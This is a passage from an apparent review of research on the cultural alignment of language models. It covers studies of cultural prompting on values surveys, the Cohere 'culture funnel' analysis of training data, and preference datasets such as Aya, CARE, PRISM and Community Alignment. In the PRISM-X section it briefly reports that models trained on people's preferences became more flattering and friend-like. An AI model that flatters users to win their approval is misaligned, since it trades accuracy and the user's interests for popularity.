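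When GPT-4o was told to be a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so its point moved by at least 2.23 units. Some increase was to be expected, because a model that starts 0.20 away has almost no room to improve and nearly any change will take it further away. But this increase was very large, and it left GPT-4o as far from Finland as it had been from the average country with no instruction.

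This suggests that GPT-4o scored well on Finland by default only because its ordinary answers happened to fall where Finland is on the map. When it was prompted to answer as a Finn, its portrayal didn't match what Finns tell interviewers, though its portrayal of Jordanians was much more accurate.

Part of the jump may come from the method. Finland's position is the average of all the interviewees' answers, while the model gives the answer of one typical person. If most Finns have signed a petition, a model playing a typical Finn will answer yes, which puts its point beyond the Finnish average. Tao and colleagues don't test this explanation and say only that the model does poorly with some of the European countries closest to its default.

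A user in Helsinki who followed Tao and colleagues' advice and specified their culture would have got answers less typical of Finnish culture than a user who didn't. Users have no way of knowing whether cultural prompting improves or worsens answers for their country, so Tao and colleagues ask developers to keep checking its effect country by country. This makes cultural prompting harder for users to rely on by themselves than it first appears.

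### Newer models and another survey

Luther and Brown tried the method for six countries on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two versions of DeepSeek. Instead of the World Values Survey, they used a questionnaire by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company. Its 24 questions yield six scores, including individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept that bosses and rulers stand above them.

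Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times per country, at the setting that makes its answers most varied, to imitate a group of respondents. The instruction told it that it was, for example, "an average person from France". Luther and Brown then added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's:

distance = |difference in score 1| + |difference in score 2| + … + |difference in score 6|

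Results for three of the newer models look like this:

| Distance without and with the country named | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 → 83 | 114 → 109 | 52 → 98 |
| India | 187 → 128 | 155 → 125 | 168 → 81 |
| China | 237 → 181 | 161 → 135 | 258 → 180 |
| Japan | 255 → 253 | 217 → 158 | 252 → 98 |
| France | 205 → 159 | 219 → 178 | 153 → 209 |
| Iran | 202 → 203 | 145 → 191 | 154 → 126 |
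| All six countries | 1,174 → 1,006 | 1,011 → 896 | 1,037 → 792 |

Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer overall. Their total distance fell by 14% for GPT-5, 11% for Claude Opus 4 and 24% for DeepSeek V3.1. (Luther and Brown report higher figures, such as 30.87% for DeepSeek V3.1, because they divide the improvement by the total after prompting rather than before.) Llama 3.1's total rose from 699 to 962. Across all eight models and six countries, the distance fell by 10%.

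The Finnish pattern also recurred. DeepSeek V3.1 was closest to the United States by default, and telling it to be American nearly doubled the distance. Llama 3.1 was closest to Iran by default, at a distance of 68, and telling it to be Iranian increased that to 136. France was the oddest case, because all eight models resembled Americans more than the French when told to be French. GPT-5, for example, was then 75 from the United States and 159 from France.

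All these distances depend on the constants that Hofstede's formulas add to each score, and the constants behind the published national scores are unknown. For this reason, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoid comparing the absolute scores of models and people in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026). Luther and Brown chose constants that put the middle of each scale at 50, and other constants would have changed every number in the table.

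Comparing two countries as portrayed by the same model avoids this weakness because the constant cancels out, and it reveals exaggeration that the distances hide. On individualism, GPT-5 put Americans 92 points above the Japanese, while Hofstede's figures put them 45 points above. On power distance, it put the Japanese 74 points above Americans, against 14 in Hofstede's figures. It also overstated the contrast between Americans and people in India, China and Iran on both scores, though it had the order right in every case. Luther and Brown also conclude that the model seems to have moved too far.

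### Letting a program write the instruction

A plain instruction can overshoot in one country and fall short in another, so a better-worded one might do less harm. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested this at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. They repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure on five open-weight models: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All five started close together in the self-expression half of the map. The line "You are a citizen of Jordan", or the equivalent for other countries, moved all of them closer to the named countries on average, so the effect doesn't depend on one company's models.

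Then they let software search for better wording. The tool, DSPy, treats an instruction as something to tune against a score:

1. A second language model proposes several ways to word the instruction.
2. The model under test answers the ten survey questions with each wording, for a set of training countries.
3. The program calculates the average distance between the answers and those countries on the map.
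4. It keeps the wordings that score best, uses them to guide further proposals and ends with the best one it has found.

In symbols, it looks for the instruction θ with the smallest average distance over the training countries C:

θ* = argmin (1/|C|) × Σ d(θ, c)

where d(θ, c) is the distance to country c when the model follows instruction θ. The researchers trained on 80% of the countries and tested on the other 20%, and repeated this until every country had been in the test group once.

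The more thorough of two search methods beat the hand-written prompt for every model except Llama 3.3 when the larger GPT-OSS model proposed the wordings. Other combinations of search method and proposing model brought little or no improvement for most models. With the best version, GPT-OSS 120B was 4.29 units closer to Jordan and 0.14 units closer to the United States than it was by default. Alignment still worsened for some countries, and Eren and colleagues call the control that prompts give "incomplete".

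Holding out countries is sensible, but training and testing used the same ten questions. The search could therefore find wording that helps a model guess those ten answers without helping it with anything else. The questions were all in English, and each allowed only a fixed set of answers.

Describing the person in more detail may also help. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* proposed an early version called anthropological prompting, and compared models with survey participants in Egypt and the United States who differed in region, sex, age, education and social class. It reported better alignment for participants from under-represented backgrounds. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gives the model a description built from the ten items of the values map. Each item improved predictions on average, and predictions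 improved overall for every country. But one item, the index of national priorities, made predictions much better for Japan and Sweden and worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

### Naming the culture or writing in its language

A Brazilian user can write to a model in Portuguese, name Brazil in the prompt, or do both. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared these options using 10 models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and 63 survey items, 24 from Hofstede and 39 from the World Values Survey. They used 11 languages, each paired with one country or region, and native speakers corrected the translations. The cultural prompts asked the model to reply from the perspective of, for example, a Brazilian person. The plain prompts asked for the perspective of a human, so that only the language hinted at a country.

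The preprint *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reports average correlations between the models' answers and those of survey respondents, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The first two columns below show how closely a model's answers to the same question vary from country to country in the way people's answers do. The last column shows how closely the overall pattern of a model's answers to 23 questions matches that of people in a given country.

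| Prompt | Variation between countries, World Values Survey | Variation between countries, Hofstede | Match with the country's overall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no culture named | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Local language, culture named | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| English, culture named | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

On every measure, naming the culture helped more than writing in its language. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English, and was clearly worse at reproducing the differences between countries. Changing the language altered the answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes had little to do with how people differ between countries. For this kind of task, a user interested in Brazil can write in English and name the country without getting worse results.

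A smaller comparison had partly similar results. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), whose title uses the acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, tested six models in English and Chinese. Naming China in an English prompt improved the match with China by 29.8%. Naming it in a Chinese prompt added only 7.5%, on top of a benefit from the language itself. Unlike in the larger study, using Chinese seems to have already provided part of the improvement.

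A more serious problem for supporters of cultural prompting is that the models mostly kept their default. For ten of the eleven cultures, their answers were closest on average to those of people in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, even when the prompt named a different culture. When an English prompt asked for an Indian perspective, the answers correlated at 0.72 with those of Americans and at 0.20 with those of Indians. When it asked for a Chinese perspective, the figures were 0.75 for Americans and 0.43 for the Chinese. Only prompts for an Arab perspective moved the models away from the default, but in English the answers then correlated more with those of Iranians (0.67) than with those of the Egyptians they were supposed to match (0.48).

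Models partly keep their default answers to moral questions even when told which culture to follow. The preprint measures how much average answers differ between countries by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. On whether homosexuality can be justified, this figure was 0.59 for people, 0.10 for models when only the language changed, and 0.29 for models when an English prompt named the culture. Naming the culture increased the variation, but only to about half of that found among people.

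GPT-5 erred in the other direction, overstating how much Americans and the Japanese differ on individualism. The two studies used different models, so the difference in topic may not fully explain the contrast. But a developer can't assume that cultural prompts always shift answers too little and that stronger wording will fix this.

### Closer, but in which direction?

Most of these studies judge an instruction by whether it brings the model closer to the country. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, also examined whether the model moved in the right direction, using eight models and eight countries on the values map. Naming a country often reduced the distance, though very unevenly, and even when the distance shrank, the model didn't always move in the right direction.

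Two invented cases show that distance and direction can give conflicting results. In the first, the model starts at (3, 1) and the country is at (0, 2), so the model should become less self-expressive and more secular. Instead it moves to (1, 0). Its distance from the country falls from 3.2 to 2.2, which counts as a success, but it has become more religious when it should have become more secular. In the second, the model starts at (1, 0) and the country is at (0, 0). The model moves in the right direction but overshoots to (−2, 0), which doubles its distance from the country.

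The first error is easy to miss and could matter more to users. A health service might see an improved score and not notice that the model now gives religious answers to people who don't want them.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* separates the size of a change from its benefit in newer models. It used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compared three ways to mention a country:

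- The user says, "I am from Jordan."
- The user asks the model to answer as if it were from Jordan.
- The user asks how someone from Jordan would answer.

For each question, the researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and the country's distribution of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit is the gap when the prompt names no country minus the gap when it names the country. They separately measured how far the answer had moved from the model's default English answer.

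| GPT-5.4 | Size of the change | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "I am from …" | 0.166 | 0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from …" | 0.193 | 0.031 |
| "How … would someone from … answer?" | 0.261 | 0.073 |

When a user mentioned a country, the model's answers changed noticeably but came hardly any closer to that country's. Asking for a prediction worked best, removing about a fifth of the original gap of 0.343. This result is better than it sounds, because the model gave a single answer and real populations are divided, so even the best possible answer would leave a gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 also did best when asked for predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 0.018 or 0.019 however the user phrased the request.

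The gains were largest on religion. Trust in institutions was much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 overstated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high trust that people report in China. All four models did poorly on Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for these countries were worse than its default answers. The models could reproduce large, well-known differences between countries but had more trouble with small ones.

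The best result is also limited, because a model that accurately predicts what a Jordanian would say may not use that information when it gives advice. A researcher may want the prediction itself, but someone who asks about a quarrel with a brother wants advice that takes it into account.

### A placebo test

When a prompt names a country, the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to that country, because models are sensitive to all kinds of additions to a prompt. Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. If those patients improve as much as the ones who took the drug, the drug didn't cause the improvement.

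In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024), Mukherjee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four models. They tested cues with and without cultural information on questions where culture ought to matter, such as those about etiquette, and on questions where it shouldn't, such as those about general knowledge. A model that uses a cultural cue properly should change its answers only to the first kind of question.

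*LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews earlier research in which only one of four models, GPT-4, varied its answers as expected in response to cultural cues. The other three also changed their answers to neutral questions, and cues without cultural content affected their answers too. For these three, a changed answer on its own is poor evidence that the model had understood the culture.

The test doesn't explain away GPT-4o's success with Jordan, since a meaningless disturbance would hardly move a model almost exactly to the right place. GPT-4 was also the most capable of the four models, so the problem may have shrunk since. But "I am from …" changed GPT-5.4's answers much more than it improved them, which looks suspiciously like the same problem. Mukherjee and colleagues' neutral questions would be easy to add to any study of cultural prompting, but none of the newer studies described here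 used them.

Another check is inverse socio-demographic prompting, in which researchers show the model what a person has said or done and ask it to guess the person's background. This avoids mistaking difficulty in playing a role for a lack of cultural knowledge. A model might recognise a Jordanian's answers and still be unable to produce them on request.

### From survey answers to useful help

Telling a model which culture to follow changes how it answers survey questions, and some of that change draws on knowledge of the culture. So far, no study has shown that the instruction also reliably changes the help the model gives in open-ended conversation. For example, a model told to answer as a Jordanian may or may not write a better letter to a Jordanian landlord.

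The surveys can't settle this, because they allow only a number or a fixed choice as an answer. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it treats users, and call for tests that use longer writing and harder tasks. Eren and colleagues add that a model in conversation can hedge, justify itself or reframe the question. Researchers at MIT have also found that survey results shift with trivial changes in how a question is asked.

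The taarof experiment comes closer to testing how models behave. Its English scenarios already named Iran, but Llama 3 still broke the custom more often than not, and every model did better in Persian. In the surveys, naming the culture helped more than using its language, but here using the language helped a great deal even though the country was already named. The models were from 2024, and the scenarios did not tell them to answer as an Iranian would, so this isn't a full test of cultural prompting. It does show that a model told which country a scenario is set in can still break that country's custom, for example by accepting the free taxi ride.

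Models answering as someone from a particular country have sometimes added clichés. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked only for numbers, but some models included remarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, answering as a Dutch person, described an ideal job leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama 3.1, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". These are anecdotes from older models, and the researchers didn't count such remarks systematically. The remarks didn't affect the scores, which depended only on the numbers.

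### Who gives the instruction?

Cultural prompting relies on users to tell the model which culture to follow, but they seldom say where they are from, as Rystrøm and colleagues pointed out. Someone who wants help with a condolence letter will usually describe the death and the family without thinking to mention a nationality. Those who do mention it will probably write something like "I am from Jordan", the wording that helped least with GPT-5.4. Few will know to ask the model to predict what a Jordanian would say.

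The model could try to infer the culture from other clues. Rajesh tested names and found that they influenced the answers, but less reliably than an explicit instruction. Language is an ambiguous clue for anyone who writes in English, Spanish or Arabic. If models use information about a culture only when it is named explicitly, people who give only implicit cues will keep getting the default answers.

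A developer can give the instruction instead, which seems to be the most practical form of cultural prompting. A bank in Amman knows where most of its customers live and can name Jordan in the system prompt once. But the instruction will also apply to its Filipino and Iraqi customers. It also equates culture with country, which most respondents to van Liemt and colleagues' survey did not do.

The developer would also have to test whether the instruction helps in each country. With GPT-4o, a company serving Jordan and Finland would have done best to name the country for Jordanian users and leave it out for Finnish users. It would have to test again with the next model, because the countries where the instruction makes alignment worse vary by model.

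## The view that culture has to enter through training data and people

A prompt can only bring out what a model has learned. If a model's training data included few Jordanian family quarrels, an instruction to answer as a Jordanian will produce a guess or a cliché, however carefully the user words it. Supporters of the third view therefore want developers to change the initial training text, the tasks and preferred answers used later in training, and the people who write and judge those tasks and answers. They worry most about the later stages, where developers now concentrate on mathematics, code and science.

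Sahu and colleagues at the research lab of the AI company Cohere made this case in June 2026 with a study of what training data contain. They argue that cultural material becomes scarcer between pretraining and post-training, a narrowing they call a "culture funnel".

### The culture funnel

Cohere's model Command A labelled 5.6 million examples from ten datasets by subject, task, any country on which the answer depended, and the kind of culture involved. The kinds were the four described earlier (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias) and a looser category, general culture, which included examples such as a sum about the cost of an Indian wedding. All other examples were labelled as having no cultural content.

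| Dataset | Type of data | Examples labelled | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by an international community | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference tuning, rated by people from 75 countries | 8,000 | 50% |
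| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI models | 2.91 million | 24% |

The widely used training sets CulturaX, Dolci, UltraFeedback and OpenThoughts differ in how much of their content is cultural, and their choice of subjects explains much of the difference. Mathematics makes up 42% of the examples in Dolci and 89% in OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample. The cultural share also drops within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it is 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

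Users bring up culture in ShareLM about twice as often as it appears in Dolci. Sahu and colleagues also surveyed 81 people, more than half of them in Canada and the United States, about where they most needed better cultural awareness. Creative writing, translation and messages ranked highest. Respondents also saw a need in medical questions, but only 3% of the medical examples in the pooled data were cultural.

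Most of the cultural material that remains after pretraining is facts and general references. Sahu and colleagues think this helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on unspoken norms. The Persian models described earlier fit that explanation, since they could state more facts about customs than they could apply.

To see what more languages would do, the researchers added them to each dataset one at a time, starting with English and then going from largest to smallest. The cultural share soon stopped rising, but the number of countries covered kept growing. Translated data are an exception, because a maths problem translated into Swahili adds nothing about East Africa.

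Countries that share a language are also unevenly represented. Of the Arabic cultural examples that could be tied to a place, 19% concerned Egypt and 5% Iraq. In Portuguese, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. A model trained on this material would have far more opportunity to learn Egyptian customs than Iraqi ones, which is at least consistent with the weak Iraqi answers described earlier.

### How well the funnel holds up

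Cultural content makes up 18% of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and 12% of Dolci, an instruction dataset, although Sahu and colleagues describe preference data as having less cultural content than instruction data. They are right about seven of the eleven subject areas, and UltraFeedback is much smaller, so it contains fewer cultural examples in total. Dolci's overall share is lower because it has so much mathematics. The figures support a large drop after pretraining and almost no culture in reasoning data, but not a steady decline in between.

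The sampling and labelling may exaggerate the first drop. The researchers took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so small languages counted for much more than they do in the full collection. A proportional sample would have contained more English and might have had a lower cultural share. The labelling model also read whole documents from the pretraining data but only the users' side of post-training examples. A long web page is more likely than a one-line request to mention a festival or a local dish. A request for a condolence note can also mention no culture even when the answer is deeply cultural.

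The measured share of cultural examples depends just as much on what counts as cultural. The labelling model put 95% of translation tasks in one of the cultural categories, whatever the text was about. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) manually filtered part of the Aya dataset, removing general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 27% of the Chinese examples, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic, against the 68% that Sahu and colleagues report for Aya as a whole. The two teams were looking for different things, but a share that depends this heavily on the definition is a rough estimate at best.

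Human checks don't settle the matter. People often disagreed about the culture label, and agreement between the model and the majority of human labellers ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect. The checks used only prompts from Aya, so they don't show how well the model labelled web pages or UltraFeedback.

None of this is likely to explain away a gap as wide as the one between 65% and 12%, and even a rough definition of culture is enough to show that a dataset of maths problems contains little of it. It is less clear whether models lose anything as a result. A model trained on a million equations could still retain what it had learned earlier about Jordanian weddings. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites, or how much cultural data a model needs. They measured how much opportunity models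 had to learn about culture, and inferred the loss of ability from that. A direct test would put the same cultural questions to one model before and after each stage of training.

Their data also come from separate public projects, so the funnel doesn't show how any particular model was trained. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish their post-training data, which may contain more or less cultural material than the public data.

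### What happened when the data carried labels

Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. The first was to train the finished model further on cultural examples alone. They translated part of Dolci into Tiny Aya's other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples, and used the 15% that had a cultural label.

For the second, they started from the version of Tiny Aya that had not been post-trained and used all 3.1 million examples. They attached the labels for subject, task, country, language and culture to each prompt and placed them before each answer. To encourage the model to learn the labels, they removed many at random, including every label on half of the prompts. They trained a second copy on the same examples without labels.

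| Change in score, percentage points | Extra training on cultural examples | Labels on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge) | −1.6 | +2.3 |

Labels clearly did better than extra training, though not on every test. Cohere's public summary lists the three gains but omits the drop on BLEnD. The gain in etiquette also depended on how the model answered. When it reasoned step by step first, as many current models do, the labels lowered its NormAd score from 68.6% to 64.7%. All of these results come from single runs, and because the labels also covered subject, task and language, the gains may not be due to the culture labels alone.

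The experiment also fits poorly with the study's title, *You Can't Align What Isn't in the Data*. The labelled version had no more cultural material than the unlabelled one, but it did better because the labels made the existing material easier to learn or use. Training on cultural material alone achieved almost nothing, though that material was mostly translated from English and selected by computer from a general dataset. Examples that local people wrote for the purpose might have worked better.

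### Native text and locally written tasks

Deeper cultural grounding would begin in pretraining, with text that people in a place wrote for one another. MSQA found hardly any English sources for its non-English questions, which shows how much a model can miss without such text. Developers would have to track which countries, communities and subjects their training data covers, as well as which languages. Some builders of regional models try to do this for a single area.

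More training text helps only up to a point. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, which reviews more than 50 papers, ranks training data coverage among the strongest predictors of performance. But it reports that performance also depends on how a model splits words into pieces, the language of the prompt and whether local people supervised the training. It also warns that large collections of cultural instructions can lose local detail as they grow.

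In instruction tuning, local people would write the tasks and the answers. The largest attempt is Aya, which Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aya Dataset*. Its organisers at Cohere built a website where fluent speakers of a language could write prompts and answers, correct existing ones or rate other people's work. The organisers asked for examples that reflected the contributors' own language, literature, history and region. Contributors earned points on a public leaderboard. 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up and produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

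Small practical decisions affected who took part. At first, contributors could sign in only through the chat service Discord, which people in some countries can't access or seldom use, so the organisers added Google accounts. Nearly half of the users worked on phones. Wolof wasn't on the original list of languages but was included because enough speakers contributed. Some listed languages were left out because they had too little material. About 68% of the users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had 346 users, and Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each.

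It is hard to tell what Aya's locally written examples changed in a model, because the results can't separate their effect from that of the other training data. Aya's organisers combined them with translated examples and existing datasets rewritten as tasks, for a collection of 513 million examples. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the training mixture included 18.9 million of the rewritten examples, over 90 times as many as people had written from scratch or corrected for the Aya dataset.

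The octopus question points to another difficulty, which is that native speakers asked for examples in their language often write about things unrelated to where they live. People also rarely think to explain what everyone around them takes for granted. Guo and colleagues got round this by recruiting students who had lived abroad and having them search social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". The students wrote 646 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese on social norms and everyday assumptions, which the earlier datasets barely covered.

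### Preferences from people of the culture

Guo and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that local judgements can improve a model. Native speakers rated, from 1 to 10, how well nine models' answers to about 3,500 questions fitted local expectations. The researchers then trained four small models to favour the best-rated answer to each question over the worst-rated one, keeping 150 questions per culture for testing.

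| Average score out of 10, before → after | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, and this training worked better than training on general-purpose preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples. Mixing in questions about foreign cultures also improved answers about the local one. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a weak start hardly improve, which would fit the idea that pretraining has to come first. Mistral fits their conclusion, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and gained the most, so the pattern is less consistent than they suggest.

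PRISM covers preferences much more broadly, but has less on any single culture. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online work platform in late 2023. Participants first described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored the replies on a sliding scale.

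Where people came from affected which models they liked. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and one of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. In the American sample, even the best choice of model would have been a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others. When the researchers simulated letting small groups choose a model for everyone, a group of 100 white Americans tended to choose one that did well for the population on average but served non-white Americans worse.

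PRISM required participants to speak English, so these are all differences between English speakers. The sample leaned towards white, Western and educated participants. A Nigerian who works online in English may have views quite unlike those of a Hausa-speaking farmer, whom PRISM has no way to include.

Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested what this feedback does to a model. They brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the second on everyone's PRISM preferences together, and the third on the same data with an adjustment for each person. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the user in its prompt.

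| Model | Picked as best first reply | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences, adjusted to each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on a varied group's preferences produced most of the benefit, and tailoring to the individual added little. Describing the user in the prompt made results worse, but this is limited evidence against prompting, because the prompted model also wrote the shortest replies and people strongly favoured longer ones. Adjusting for length removed much of that model's disadvantage, and also much of the advantage of training on the group's preferences.

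The trained models also became more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, though these may not be good for them over time. The experiment shows that preference data from many countries can make a model more popular with the people who supplied the data, but it didn't measure whether the model understood anyone's culture better. Some of the popularity came from traits that would please people almost anywhere.

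### Answers that differ enough to choose between

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that recruiting a more varied group of raters may not be enough, because raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. In their example, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model offers four secular replies, a religious rater has to choose one of them, and the dataset will record a preference for secular comfort.

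A polling company asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between four replies to everyday requests. One was an ordinary Llama reply, and the researchers had selected the other three to reflect different values. In every country, people's choices were spread widely across the values map. The English replies of 21 models fell almost entirely in the map's secular, self-expressive quarter and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew sets of four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values.

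To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" at once, and the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. Models trained on these more varied sets could learn any of the four directions on the map, beating their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time. Models trained on ordinary sets, even PRISM's replies from 21 models, stayed close to chance. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from varied choices, but not that they have learned what real Brazilians or Indians want.

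Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and participants explained their choice in their own words for 44% of them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people in the same country disagree. The dataset covers no African country and only one in Asia. The training experiment used PRISM's prompts, not these people's judgements.

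Zhang and colleagues complicate the third view by stating that models don't lack knowledge of different values and that the problem is their default behaviour. A single English sentence drew out many of the religious and traditional answers. The models therefore already had knowledge of these broad values, and human preferences were needed to decide when to use it. They may not have knowledge of more specific things, such as a Murut funeral or the slang for Iraqi banknotes.

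### Thick description and local experts

A rating records which answer somebody preferred but leaves out most of what made it suitable. Scholars in anthropology and the humanities would supply the rest through thick description, an account that includes people's own reasons and circumstances. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the idea famous with the example of a closing eyelid. *Culture in the Code* (2026) recounts that the movement could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and that an observer needs to know the intention and the social setting to tell them apart.

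*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example. People in the Trobriand Islands used to cross dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A list of the exchanges would make this look like a pointless trade. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski explained that the objects were signs of achievement and social standing to the people who exchanged them.

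A thin training example about the Iranian taxi ride would pair the driver's offer with the correct reply. A thick one would also explain who the two people are, why the driver makes the offer, how the passenger might recognise a sincere one, and how each would feel if the passenger simply got out. A model trained on many thick examples would be more likely to respond well to a neighbour's dinner invitation, where the rule for taxis may not apply.

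Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, turn this into a design aim, which they call "thick outputs". To produce them, a model must have an adequate picture of a clearly limited cultural setting, be able to express several layers of meaning, and respond to the context and intent in the user's message. They don't think more data will be enough by itself, because culture has further detail at every scale. They say developers should pick a narrow target and aim for the competence of an ordinary person in that setting.

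Their shorter commentary, *Taming Cultural Fractals*, suggests Indonesian business culture or Vietnamese family dynamics as targets. It recommends collecting material through interviews, focus groups and fieldwork, and training raters to recognise and reward answers with cultural depth. Anthropologists and other local experts would be involved at every stage, from defining the target to reviewing the finished model's conversations.

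Orlowski and colleagues argue for the method but don't test it. They also hold that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions and isn't a general property of a model, which would make it hard for a developer to show that the method had worked. Ratings are also somewhat ill-suited to teaching thickness, because each one reduces a rich judgement to a number. Written explanations like those in Community Alignment preserve more of that judgement.

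Thick description has also been slow, because a person had to write and interpret every account. Kommers and colleagues think language models can now do part of that work, which would allow large systems to use such accounts. But a model could invent a convincing reason for a custom it doesn't know. Guo and colleagues found overgeneralisations in existing cultural datasets, such as the claim that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish. Somebody from the place would still have to check what the model wrote.

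### Cost, scarce annotators and lost abilities

Cohere concedes in its summary of the funnel study that community-sourced data are expensive and hard to gather for every subject, task and place. But a single project can be fairly cheap. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so 1,500 participants would have earned about £16,000 in total. Community Alignment paid much more, between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. Guo and colleagues improved their models with fewer than 3,000 training questions. The expense comes mainly from repeating such work for hundreds of cultures and redoing it as customs change.

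Finding the people may be harder than paying them. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese native speakers did most of the work for CARE. When others rated a sample of the same answers, the ratings agreed closely, at 0.84 or higher on the same scale. This is encouraging, and much closer than the agreement on which prompts count as cultural at all. But only one additional Arab annotator checked the ratings, which is very few for such a varied region. People who have similar educations and have lived abroad may also agree with one another more than with people in their home countries.

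In their follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for missing annotators by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall. But they identified a real person's favourite only 40% of the time when they could read that person's conversations, and 32% when they held their own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. They were also much more alike than the real participants. A simulation can therefore estimate which model will be popular, but it would lose many of the differences that developers recruit people to find.

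Even real participants usually have little say in what happens after they give feedback. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people whose feedback improves a model don't typically share in the profits. This is one reason some communities want authority over their data.

Finally, teaching a model about culture could make it worse at something else. Tiny Aya lost five points in mathematics after extra training on cultural examples alone, but the version trained on the full mixture with labels did as well in mathematics as the one without them. *CultureLLM* (2024), which describes training on survey-based cultural data, reports no harm to general tasks in Llama 2. The loss seems to depend more on the training method than on the subject.

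## The view that matching a culture is the wrong goal

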